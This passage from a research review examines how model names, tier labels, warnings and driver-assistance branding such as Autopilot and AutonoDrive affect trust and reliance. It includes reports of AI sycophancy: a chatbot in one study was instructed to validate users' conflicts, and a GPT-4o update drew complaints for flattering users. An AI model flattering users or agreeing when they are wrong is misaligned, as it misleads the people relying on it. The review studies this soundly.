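A gain of 7 milliseconds is about 1%, which would hardly matter outside a laboratory. There is also reason to doubt that expectations caused it. A placebo should work better on people who believe in it, but only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI, and the gain did not depend on whether they had.

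In an online follow-up, 90 people read the bad description and predicted how they would do on the task without performing it. Of these, 46 had to answer questions about the text correctly before they could continue. These people no longer expected to get more letters right with the AI, but they still expected to be faster with it and to do slightly better overall.

A modest tier label may therefore do little to lower people's existing expectations of anything called AI. In the star-rating experiment, by contrast, a lower rating was associated with lower satisfaction, but those participants had seen a five-star model beside the lower-rated one. Labels may matter more when people can compare them, as they can in a menu of models.

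None of this measures reliance on an AI's answers, because the imaginary systems gave none.

### "Algorithm", "AI" and "Advanced"

A single word can change people's opinions of a system they know little about. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) gave each of 397 people one of ten terms, including "computer", "robot", "machine learning" and "sophisticated statistical model". They asked, for example, how complex the system was, how far humans could control it and whether it had intentions. They also asked how it would compare with a human at 13 tasks, from recommending purchases to diagnosing mental illness.

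In a second experiment, 622 people read a short story about a worker named Chris. In some versions a system assigned him maintenance work in a factory, and in others it judged his performance from recordings of his customer calls. The researchers called the system an algorithm, an automated system, artificial intelligence, a computer program, a robot or a sophisticated statistical model, and used a human manager for comparison. Readers rated how fair the decision was and how much they trusted it to be good.

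The term used for a system affected how people pictured it, such as how complex it seemed, and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it. Langer and colleagues point out that many earlier studies told participants almost nothing about a system except a term such as "algorithm" or "AI". Two studies could therefore reach different conclusions about whether people trust automated decisions just because they used different terms.

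The terms "robot" and "statistical model" describe different kinds of thing, so it is reasonable to expect different abilities from them. This makes them less like model names, since people choosing between Haiku and Opus know that both are AI models.

The researchers also excluded 30 people who could not remember which term they had read. That makes sense in an experiment about words, but the effect of a model name in daily chatbot use would be an average over users who notice the name and users who don't.

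Trustworthiness labels also affect how people judge a product. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with traffic-light labels for low, medium or high trustworthiness. Labels indicating higher trustworthiness raised trust, willingness to use the product and the price people thought it was worth, but not their opinion of the brand. Products without a label got about the same ratings as those with a medium one.

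If the same holds for chatbots, people may assume a model is average when its name gives no clue to its rank. They would then expect too little of Fable and too much of Luna.

Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, came closer to measuring reliance, because they recorded whether people changed their own judgements to match the system's. Forty-two students from computer science courses in the United States did a practice job interview by video call. Some days later, they read transcripts of six of their answers and rated each from 0 to 100 for how concise it was and how anxious they sounded. They then read about an AI model that had supposedly analysed the interview.

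| | "Basic" description | "Advanced" description |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A graduate student | Meta AI |
| Method | Decision tree | Deep neural network |
| Training data | 150 interview transcripts | 63 million news articles and over 100 interview transcripts |
| Stated complexity | Basic | Advanced |

Each student read one of the two descriptions. Trained researchers, rather than a model, had scored the interviews by hand, in the same way for both groups. The students saw these scores presented as the AI's output and rated 12 of their answers, including the six they had rated before.

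| Measure | Result for "Advanced" | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of the student's ratings towards the system's | More | 0.004 |
| Match between the student's ratings and the system's | Closer | 0.007 |
| Agreement with the system's written advice | Higher | 0.031 |
| Willingness to apply that advice | Higher | 0.044 |
| Willingness to use the system in future | No clear difference | 0.061 |
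| Trust questionnaire | No clear difference | 0.269 |

Testing six measures makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference by chance. After a standard correction for this (Holm's method), only the two measures that compare the students' own scores with the system's, shown in the first two rows, remain significant. If one student from each group were picked at random, the one who had read "Advanced" would have moved further about 76% of the time.

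The students' scores shifted even though their answers to the trust questionnaire did not clearly differ. A study that used only the questionnaire would have missed the effect. But trust was somewhat higher in the "Advanced" group, and 42 people are too few to show that trust was unaffected.

The result also does not show over-reliance. The scores came from trained people who followed set rules, so a student who moved towards them may have become more accurate. To detect over-reliance, Chu and colleagues would have had to include some plainly wrong scores and check whether students moved towards those too.

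The developer's name resembles a family name such as Gemini, and "Advanced" resembles a tier label. But the students read both along with technical details, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The students also had to pass a quiz on the description before continuing, which ensured that they took it in. People who use a model such as Opus don't have to take a quiz on its name first, so the effect would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

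### A chatbot called Alex

Giving an AI adviser a human first name may make people more willing to follow its advice. Erik Hermann and Max Alberhasky tested this in *The Trusted Partner for financial decision making: Romantic partner or AI?*, which Dolan (2026) describes in *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted*. Hermann and Alberhasky asked 298 people in relationships to imagine inheriting $10,000 and to choose between a risky fund and a safer one. Their romantic partner, a robo-adviser (an automated investment service) or a robo-adviser called Alex then advised them to switch to the other fund.

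People were more willing to take advice from a robo-adviser named Alex than from one without a name, and about as willing to take it from Alex as from their partner. The difference between the two robo-advisers came mainly from affective trust, the feeling that an adviser cares about the person, and less from belief in the adviser's skill.

This experiment isolated the effect of a name better than the others did, but it compared a name with no name, which is unlike most choices AI companies face. Claude and Gemini already have names, and the result does not show whether people would follow more advice under one name than under another. The dissertation on coach and expert names is a closer test of that question.

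Participants risked no real money and reported only how likely they were to follow the advice. Dolan quotes Hermann's warning that people may behave differently when the consequences are real. The choice also had no single correct answer, since a cautious person and a bold one could sensibly pick different funds.

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) also used the name Alex, but let people talk to the chatbot. They recruited 400 people in each of six countries (Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States) to chat with it for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

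One version of the chatbot was called Alex, or a local equivalent, and had a human emoji. It wrote informally and varied the speed and length of its replies. The plainer version had a robot emoji and a neutral, steady style. The researchers separately varied how warm and sociable the chatbot was, which gave four combinations.

After the conversation, participants played a trust game with a real reward at stake, deciding how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. People who had used the most humanlike version entrusted almost the same amount as those who had used the least humanlike one. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations, and the experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations or more.

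The humanlike design did lead people to rate the chatbot as more humanlike, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and to send more messages. They did not rate it as more competent or more intelligent. This fits the finding by Kadambi and colleagues that trust depends more on competence than on warmth.

The effects on trust may have differed between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in the more humanlike chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less trust in a version with the name and informal style but without the extra warmth. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat these results as exploratory because only about 100 people in each country used each version.

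Alex raised trust as a financial adviser but not as a conversation partner, possibly because people who had only read about the adviser had little to judge except its name, while those who had chatted for four minutes could also judge the replies. In an earlier part of the same research, 1,100 people in ten countries described what had made a chatbot seem human or not. They most often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), how well the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%).

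The measures also differ. A trust game mainly measures whether people think the other player intends to treat them fairly. Someone might entrust no extra points to Alex and still believe its answer about a tax deadline. The experiment also changed the name together with the emoji, tone and timing, so in principle the name could have raised trust while an irritating style lowered it.

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested humanlike designs for a system that supports financial decisions, with 1,256 participants. Humanlike design lowered perceived risk indirectly, by raising both emotional trust and trust in the system's ability. Among participants who knew little about finance, a system that seemed more human also seemed more capable and therefore less risky.

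The checking rule implies that people who see less risk have less reason to check. That would be worst for people with little financial knowledge, who are also the least able to notice a mistake without checking. But Reani and colleagues measured how risky people thought the system was, which may not match how carefully they would read its advice.

### What each experiment measured

The table compares these experiments with one on warning labels from *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). "Behaviour" means something people did, not an opinion or a stated intention.

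| Study | What differed | Opinion | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klesel and Messer | Star rating and energy grade | Lower ratings from people who chose three stars | Energy grades changed which model people chose; prompting was similar |
| *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* | Whether an AI was supposedly helping | Higher expectations and self-ratings in most comparisons | No clear change in puzzles solved |
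| Kloft and colleagues | Good or bad description; AI supposedly on or off | High expectations with either description | Slightly faster and more accurate with the AI "on" |
| Langer and colleagues | General term for the system | Trust and perceived complexity changed | Not measured |
| Pfeuffer | Trustworthiness label | Better labels raised trust | Not measured |
| Chu and colleagues | Developer, method, data and "Basic" or "Advanced" | No clear change in trust | Ratings moved closer to the system's |
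| Hermann and Alberhasky, in Dolan | Named Alex or not named | More willing to follow advice from Alex | Not measured |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Name, emoji, style and warmth | More humanlike, but not more competent | More messages; no change in the trust game |
| Reani and colleagues | Humanlike design | More trust and, through it, less perceived risk | Not measured |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Warning above the chat | Slightly less trust | Not measured |

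Only Chu and colleagues measured something close to reliance, and none of these experiments counted how many wrong answers people accepted. The studies that changed a single word or name measured only opinions and intentions. The studies that measured behaviour changed several things at once, or described an AI that gave no answers.

### Warnings above the chat

A company worried about over-reliance could keep an impressive name and add a warning. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether a warning works against sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users even when the users are wrong. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot based on GPT-4o that was told to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified.

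Some people saw no warning, while the others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The mildest said only that the chatbot was an AI and not a human. A stronger one warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the strongest added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The table shows how each banner changed people's answers compared with no banner, in standard deviations. Performance trust concerns the chatbot's ability, and moral trust concerns its honesty and intentions. If a warning worked, people would become less sure they had been right in the conflict and more willing to repair the relationship.

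| Banner | Performance trust | Moral trust | Belief in having been right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is an AI | Less than 0.08 either way | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| It may agree when you are wrong | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same, with the harm it can do | −0.11 | −0.16 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The two explicit warnings lowered both kinds of trust by a small but statistically significant amount. They also made people slightly less likely to say they would use the chatbot again. None of the changes in the last two columns was significant. The researchers conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic chatbot but don't reliably reduce its influence.

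The strongest warning lowered performance trust by 0.11 and people's belief that they had been right by 0.09. Only one of these effects was statistically significant, but they are too similar in size to show that the warning affected trust more than influence. Given the uncertainty, the explicit warnings could have reduced people's belief that they had been right by as much as 0.2 standard deviations. The clearest negative result is that the strongest warning did not make people much more willing to repair the relationship.

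All of these outcomes come from questionnaires. Nobody recorded whether the participants later apologised, and because each person discussed a different conflict, there was no set of correct answers about who had been in the wrong.

The warnings had no clear effect on how much people felt understood and validated by the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophantic advice may influence people through this feeling, which would explain how someone could think less of a chatbot and still be swayed by it. If so, a more modest model name would offer little protection against flattery, since it gives users much less information than the warnings did, and none about flattery.

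## Driver-assistance names in surveys, on the road and before regulators

Car makers were selling systems called Autopilot and Super Cruise before chatbots became popular. These Level 2 systems steer and control speed together, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. A name that suggests the car can drive itself may lead drivers to stop watching, and they may then have only seconds to correct a mistake by the system.

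Level 2 is part of a 0-to-5 scale developed by the standards body SAE International. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by car insurers, sets out the scale in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019). A Level 1 system handles one part of the driving, such as speed. A Level 3 system does all the driving and monitors the road, while the human stands by in case the system signals for help. Responsibility for supervising shifts from the driver to the machine between Levels 2 and 3. The two levels can look alike from the driver's seat, since the wheel turns by itself in both.

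### Five names without the car brands

In October and November 2018, IIHS surveyed 2,005 US drivers by telephone. Each driver heard two names, picked at random from five Level 2 systems, and said which activities would be safe while each system was on. The interviewers did not mention the car brands or describe the systems. Teoh (2019), in *Driving Automation Research Program*, gives the share of drivers who thought each activity safe.

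| Activity | Autopilot (Tesla) | ProPilot Assist (Nissan) | Super Cruise (Cadillac) | Driving Assistant Plus (BMW) | Traffic Jam Assist (Audi, Acura) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands off the wheel | 48% | 33% | 27% | 27% | 21% |
| Feet away from the pedals | 37% | 30% | 37% | 25% | 25% |
| Talking on a mobile phone | 34% | 26% | 26% | 27% | 22% |
| Texting | 16% | 9% | 9% | 10% | 9% |
| Taking a nap | 6% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

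About 800 people answered for each name, so the 15-point gap between Autopilot and ProPilot Assist in the first row is very unlikely to be due to chance. Teoh's journal article on the survey, *What's in a Name?* (not the study of chat partners with the same title), concludes that Autopilot had the strongest effect. The other four names differed less from one another.

The names also misled people about which system allowed hands-free driving. Super Cruise was the only one of the five that let drivers take their hands off the wheel without a warning, because it used a camera to check where they were looking. Yet far fewer people thought this was safe with Super Cruise than with Autopilot.

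This survey isolates the effect of a name better than most of the AI experiments do, because respondents were told only the systems' names. But they may already have known something about Autopilot, which had been in the news after fatal crashes. Some will have thought of Tesla when they heard the name, and others of aircraft, so the survey can't separate the effect of the word's meaning from that of the product's reputation.

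Tesla objected that the sample did not represent Tesla owners or people who had used Autopilot (Sumagaysay, 2019, *Study*). Tesla added that if IIHS opposed the name "Autopilot", it should presumably oppose "Automobile" too. An IIHS spokesman replied that the survey was meant to measure what the names suggest to the general public. Tesla was right about the sample, since few respondents had driven a car with a Level 2 system. But the survey does represent first-time users, who have little experience to weigh against the name. According to the IIHS study itself, what people think of a system does not predict how they will drive.

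Another 2018 survey, by the motoring organisation AAA, asked about such names as a group. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey Finds Names of Automated Driving Systems Causing Confusion*, 40% of 1,003 US drivers expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves. There is no comparison figure for drivers who heard a plainer name, so some of the 40% might have expected the same of any new car technology.

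### What regular users do

Experience does not seem to make drivers more careful. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli surveyed about 200 regular users each of Super Cruise, ProPILOT Assist and Autopilot for *Habits attitudes and expectations of regular users of partial driving*. All three groups said they were more likely to do things unrelated to driving with the system on than with it off. This partly answers Tesla's objection by showing that owners also let their attention wander, but the pattern also held for a system called "Assist".

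Differences between these groups of owners would not show the effect of a name, because the systems and their owners may differ in other ways. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* explains that Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, while the other two systems require hands on it almost all the time. The systems also regain a driver's attention in different ways. People choose their own cars, so Tesla and Nissan owners may have differed before they used the systems.

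Drivers may come to rely heavily on a system even if its name is modest. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes a study in which ten volunteers drove a Volvo with a system called Pilot Assist. After a month, they were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as they were at the start. Ten drivers are too few for a precise estimate, but the change is very large.

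How a system handles steering may also matter. Some systems stay on when the driver makes small steering corrections. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, people whose cars worked this way were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. These are stated intentions, and the respondents owned different cars, so the steering may not fully explain the difference.

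### AutonoDrive and DriveAssist

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety funded *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020), an on-road experiment with 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system. They all drove the same Cadillac with Super Cruise for about 31 miles on a quiet motorway, with a researcher in the passenger seat. The researchers hid the car's logos and gave the system an invented name, "AutonoDrive" for half the drivers and "DriveAssist" for the other half. Drivers learned to use it from a printed guide, a video or a demonstration on the road.

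The training differed in much more than the name. The AutonoDrive materials stressed what the system could do and how much work it saved, while the DriveAssist materials stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. The AutonoDrive guide showed a smiling driver with her hands behind her head, and the DriveAssist guide showed a driver with her hands in her lap, near the wheel. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video was energetic but hurried through the limitations in a flat voice. Neither version contained anything false or left out important safety information.

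After the training, 88 of the 90 drivers correctly answered that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. But when the researchers described eight possible collisions, the AutonoDrive group was more confident in all eight that the car would avoid the crash by itself. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety gives the example of a construction worker standing in the road, a hazard that all the training materials said the system could not handle.

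| Measure | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist |
|---|---|---|
| Knew, after driving, that the system does not respond to cars at the sides | 44% | 84% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel, first two-minute sample | 81% | 61% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel, all four samples | 88% | 77% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals, all four samples | 70% | 54% |
| Took more than five seconds to retake the wheel | 23% | 6% |
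| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was | 42% | 11% |

Drivers could know that they must supervise the system and still not do it. Similarly, a chatbot user could agree that "AI can make mistakes" and accept a wrong answer anyway.

Not all of these differences are signs of danger. Super Cruise allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel, so their hands-free time measures confidence rather than mistakes. Both groups used the system for 92% to 93% of the route and drove at about the same speed.

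The best test of over-reliance came when the car reached the edge of the area where Super Cruise works. The system returned control without advance notice, beeping and flashing a red light on the steering wheel. The researchers had chosen four seconds as the limit for a safe response before comparing the groups, and at that limit the difference between the two names was not significant (p = 0.22). The difference at five seconds looks larger, but it amounts to roughly nine people against two. The researcher also told some slow drivers to take the wheel, which makes the longest times unreliable. The foundation's summary lists the five-second result among its key findings but omits the four-second one.

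The type of training had a clearer effect on this test. Drivers who had watched a demonstration in the car were the least likely to retake the wheel within four seconds (p = 0.043), perhaps because they had already seen the system work.

The gap in hands-off time between the DriveAssist and AutonoDrive groups narrowed during the drive, from 20 percentage points in the first sample to about 8 points over the other three (calculated from the averages). It narrowed because the DriveAssist drivers took their hands off the wheel more, while the AutonoDrive drivers did not become more cautious. Similarly, in the questionnaires, the DriveAssist group was more confident after driving than before about five of the eight collisions, although the drive had not tested the system on them. The AutonoDrive group's answers did not change significantly.

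These drivers had about 35 minutes in which very little went wrong, whereas the over-trusting user in the Beta example kept seeing wrong answers. The drivers could learn that the system was good at following a quiet motorway, and some seem to have concluded that it was good at other things too.

An earlier experiment found that too favourable a description can end up lowering trust. Beggiato and Krems (2013), as summarised by Singer and Jenness, gave 51 people one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. One description was accurate, one left out possible problems and one added problems that did not exist. Over three drives in a simulator, the people who had not read about the problems went from high trust to the lowest trust of the three groups, as contrast theory predicts. The two experiments' results may differ because drivers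 have to encounter a system's limits before they can be disappointed by them.

Drivers can also forget warnings. In a follow-up by Beggiato and colleagues (2015), 15 people drove the same route ten times over two months. They tended to forget limitations they had learned about in training but had not encountered on the road.

### Separating the name from the training

Nobody knows how much of the AutonoDrive effect came from the name, since the photographs or the narrator's tone might have produced all of it. To find out, researchers would have to give some drivers the name AutonoDrive with the cautious training and others the name DriveAssist with the enthusiastic training. If the first group still drove more like the original AutonoDrive drivers, the name would be the cause. The study would need more than 90 people, since the name alone presumably has a smaller effect than the name and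 training combined.

A more recent German study has the same limitation. In *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, Czupi and Shi (2025) showed 37 employees of a federal road research institute videos of dashboard displays for seven automated systems. Nineteen saw descriptive names such as Assisted Mode and Automated Mode, most with a short reminder of the driver's role, such as "Please supervise and correct". The other 18 saw names in the style of real products, such as Premium Cruise and Ultimate Pilot, without reminders.

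The group with descriptive names and reminders answered 73% of questions about their own role correctly, compared with 50% for the other group. They did not clearly know more about which activities the systems allowed (53% against 44%). More than half of the first group said they had used the reminders to answer, so the names may have contributed little.

The participants also tried to order the seven names from least to most automated. Six of the 19 people given descriptive names got the order right, and none of the 18 given other names did. The task is similar to sorting Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and the result suggests that people can learn a ranking more easily from plain words. But 13 of the 19 still made a mistake, even though they had read an explanation of the driving modes beforehand. The group with descriptive names was also better at sorting the systems' icons, which were identical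 for everyone, so part of its advantage must have come from something other than the wording of the names it was sorting.

As with the AI experiments, no study of driver-assistance systems seems to have both isolated the name and recorded what people did.

The link from names to crashes is weaker still. IIHS lists three fatal Tesla crashes, in 2016, 2018 and 2019, in which Autopilot was on. US investigators named over-reliance on the system as a factor in one fatal crash, and a member of their board worried that the name might persuade drivers to stop paying attention. But Sumagaysay reports that the family of the driver killed in 2016 said he had known his car was not autonomous. People can stop supervising a system because it has worked well for months, whatever they think its name means.

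Indirect evidence suggests that how a system is described can affect how drivers respond in an emergency. Singer and Jenness describe a simulator study by Körber and colleagues (2018) in which some people read an introduction designed to raise their trust in a Level 3 system and others read one designed to lower it. The first group looked away from the road more, reacted more slowly when the system handed over control in a critical situation, and crashed more often. However, the study varied a whole introduction, not just a name, and people do not have to supervise a Level 3 system constantly.

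Crash statistics are unlikely to settle the question. Teoh warns in a presentation that comparing insurance claims from before and after Autopilot's introduction does not isolate the system's effect, because Tesla added other features at the same time. The effect of its name would be even harder to isolate. A name change with no change to the car would help, and Tesla has recently come close to making one.

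### California's case against Tesla

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, accused Tesla in July 2022 of misleading consumers. Stempel reported in *Tesla must face California's false-marketing claims concerning Autopilot* that an administrative judge refused Tesla's request to dismiss the case. The judge held that the accusations, if true, would justify action against the company.

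The dispute concerned Tesla's advertising from May 2021 onwards. Tesla had used the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and claimed that its system could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the cars could not drive themselves then and still could not when the case ended.

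After a five-day hearing in July 2025, the judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December the DMV accepted the finding that both terms were misleading and broke state law, but it put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". By 17 February 2026 it had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, avoiding the dealer suspension, as California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced.

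Tesla also went to court to overturn the ruling. According to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, the company argues that the DMV presented no evidence of actual confusion among California consumers. Tesla also says nobody can buy or use the features without getting repeated warnings that the car needs constant supervision.

The DMV compared what Tesla's words suggested with what its cars could do. It did not measure whether drivers who had seen the word "Autopilot" watched the road less than they would have under another name, so the ruling does not answer that research question, even if it stands. A term can be misleading by the DMV's standard without changing how anyone drives, for example if every buyer reads the warnings and follows them.

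The AutonoDrive materials contained no false statements, and nearly everyone who studied them understood the driver's duty. Those drivers were still more confident and more relaxed at the wheel. Tesla's point about its warnings is therefore a better defence against the charge of deceiving people than against the charge of making them careless.

A separate lawsuit shows how hard it can be to prove who relied on a claim. Customers in California say Tesla misled them by stating on its website that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that they could not sue as a group for now because they could not show that every buyer had seen the statement, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reported. The court did not decide whether the statement was false.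 Buyers are more likely to have seen a product's name than a sentence on a website, but that doesn't prove the name influenced them.

Tesla has since gone further in Europe and dropped "self-driving" from the system's name. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla's European websites began calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in October, while the US site kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Dutch regulators had approved the system in April but stressed that a car equipped with it "is not self-driving".

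Comparing drivers who know the system by different names would not isolate the effect of the name. The version that the Dutch regulators approved is more restrictive than the American one, and European roads and drivers differ. In California, Tesla replaced several packages with a monthly subscription at about the same time as it changed the name, and many drivers there will go on calling the system Autopilot. A comparison of new buyers just before and just after the European name change would be more informative, provided that Tesla did not alter the software in the same weeks.

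### How far chatbots resemble cars

A Level 2 system does one job and the driver should always supervise it, so any name that discourages supervision is a bad one. How much a chatbot user should check, by contrast, depends on the task.

The danger to a driver is also immediate and physical, so by the checking rule, drivers should be very hard to persuade to stop watching the road. Suppose someone would give up 10 minutes to avoid watching the road for an hour, and counts a serious crash as losing five years. Watching is then worthwhile unless the chance of a crash in an unwatched hour is below about 1 in 260,000. A thousand hours without trouble can't show that a system is that reliable, but they can easily make it feel reliable. Drivers encounter too few failures to learn from, while chatbot users may encounter many without noticing.

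Many Level 2 systems detect whether the driver is holding the wheel or looking ahead, and sound an alarm if not, but a chatbot usually can't detect whether anyone has checked its answer. However, chatbot users seldom have to act as quickly as drivers. They can check an answer the next morning, before signing a contract, whereas a driver who has stopped paying attention can't make up for it later.

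"Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" describe who does the driving, and people can compare that description with the facts. Model names such as "Opus" and "Sol" do not describe how work is divided between the model and its user, so a rule against misleading names like California's would be harder to apply to them. Mode labels are closer to the driver-assistance names, because someone who reads "Extended Thinking" above an answer might assume that the model has already done the checking.

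## Observations of people choosing between named chatbots

Few people used ChatGPT's reasoning models when they had to pick them from a menu. On 10 August 2025, three days after the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the share of people using a reasoning model on a given day had risen from less than 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the paid Plus plan (posts reproduced in LatestLY, 2025). The software developer Simon Willison (2025) concluded from the earlier figures that few people had used the old menu to upgrade from GPT-4o.

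GPT-5's router gave some people a reasoning model without their asking for one, so the later figures don't show that more people had started to choose. The earlier figures are also only a rough measure of menu use. They would count someone who picked a reasoning model once a week on only one day in seven, and would never count someone who had switched to another model that doesn't reason, such as GPT-4.1.

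The figures also don't show why so few people switched. Many may have been content with quick answers, and others may not have understood the menu. GPT-4o answered directly, while o4-mini, despite its similar name, reasoned first. There appears to be no published survey of what ordinary users think the names in these menus mean.

### How far people move from the default

In December 2025 OpenAI stopped routing harder questions to reasoning models for people on its free plan and its cheaper Go plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that these users now got GPT-5.2 Instant by default. According to The Decoder, the likely reason was that most users don't want to wait for reasoning models, which can take several minutes to answer.

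In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The number may be several times higher, since ChatGPT already had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

The 0.1% figure also understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could select it. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) points out that only paying subscribers had a model menu at the time. If, for illustration, one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a menu.

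People may use one model most but prefer another's answers when the names are hidden. Scale AI, a company that supplies and evaluates AI training data, runs a chat application that lets users switch between models from several companies at any time. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) shows that users sent far more messages to GPT-4.1 than to any other model. But when the application hid the names and asked users to compare answers, GPT-5 Chat ranked first and Claude Opus 4.1 second, while GPT-4.1 tied for third with other models. GPT-4.1's popularity could reflect its name, its place in the menu or habit.

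In Klesel and Messer's star-rating experiment, everyone had to choose a model, and nearly all of those who saw only stars took the higher-rated one. Most ChatGPT users seem never to choose a model. A tier label can sway the minority who open the menu, and everyone else gets the default the company sets.

### The GPT-5 launch

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu at the same time. A router chose among several models behind the new name, and users could not see which one it had picked. Platformer describes two kinds of complaint that soon filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit. Some people had lost a model they relied on for work, or suspected that the router was sending their questions to cheaper, weaker models. Others grieved, including one user who wrote in a post with 10,000 upvotes that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression,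 with a warmth that "felt... human".

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days. Altman also raised the limits on reasoning and promised a "UI change to indicate which model is working". He wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt stronger than to earlier kinds of technology, and that suddenly withdrawing models they depended on had been a mistake. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

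GPT-5 behaved differently from GPT-4o, so users who protested may have missed the older model's enthusiasm rather than its name. VentureBeat (2025) reports that OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-5 less sycophantic, cutting the share of sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6%, and had also made it less effusive and had it use fewer emojis.

Two other episodes suggest that people respond to a model's behaviour even when much of the name stays the same. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o without renaming it, and users complained about "cartoonish" flattery until the company withdrew the update. On 2 August that year, about 200 people gathered in San Francisco for a mock funeral for Claude 3, which Anthropic had shut down. The mourners missed the old model's voice, even though newer models were still called Claude.

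Later events are harder to interpret. OpenAI used the complaints to make GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer, and let people choose a style such as Friendly. Techzine reports that Plus and Pro subscribers had needed more time to move creative work, such as generating ideas, to the newer models. Some still wanted GPT-4o in 2026. One wrote that other models could say "I love you", but "only GPT‑4o made me feel it". The new models may have been poor imitations, with extra safeguards that discouraged close relationships. Or some users may have valued GPT-4o for being GPT-4o, so that no replacement under another name would have satisfied them. To distinguish between these explanations, OpenAI would have had to give some users the old model under the new name, or the new model under the old one.

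The complaint about the hidden router, by contrast, was that users didn't know which model had answered. Without that information, they can't learn which model to trust. If GPT-5 gives a bad answer about tax, the user can't tell whether to blame the fast model or the reasoning model, and may trust both less.

### Comparisons with the names hidden

In a blind comparison, people judge models' answers without seeing the models' names. Soon after GPT-5 launched, an anonymous developer set up a public website where visitors saw pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from GPT-4o and one from GPT-5 without reasoning, and voted for the one they preferred. VentureBeat reported that a slight majority of the people who posted their results on social media had preferred GPT-5.

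The published results are weak evidence of what most users prefer. Visitors chose whether to take the test and whether to publish their results, and someone who had loudly defended GPT-4o might not have published a result favouring GPT-5. The shortest version had only five rounds, so a person with no preference would pick the same model in at least four of them 37.5% of the time. In the 20-round version, the same person would get an equally lopsided result, 16 or more out of 20, only about 1% of the time.

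The developer also told both models to give short, unformatted answers so that they would be harder to tell apart in the blind test. This removed GPT-4o's more expansive style, which was part of what people missed about it.

Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings of AI models, ran a more careful comparison of the same two models. Its 490 paid raters held 850 personal conversations, for example to vent or ask for sensitive advice. Raters wrote a prompt and judged two replies, labelled A and B in random order, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred GPT-4o 48% of the time and GPT-5 43% of the time, and rated the other 9% as ties.

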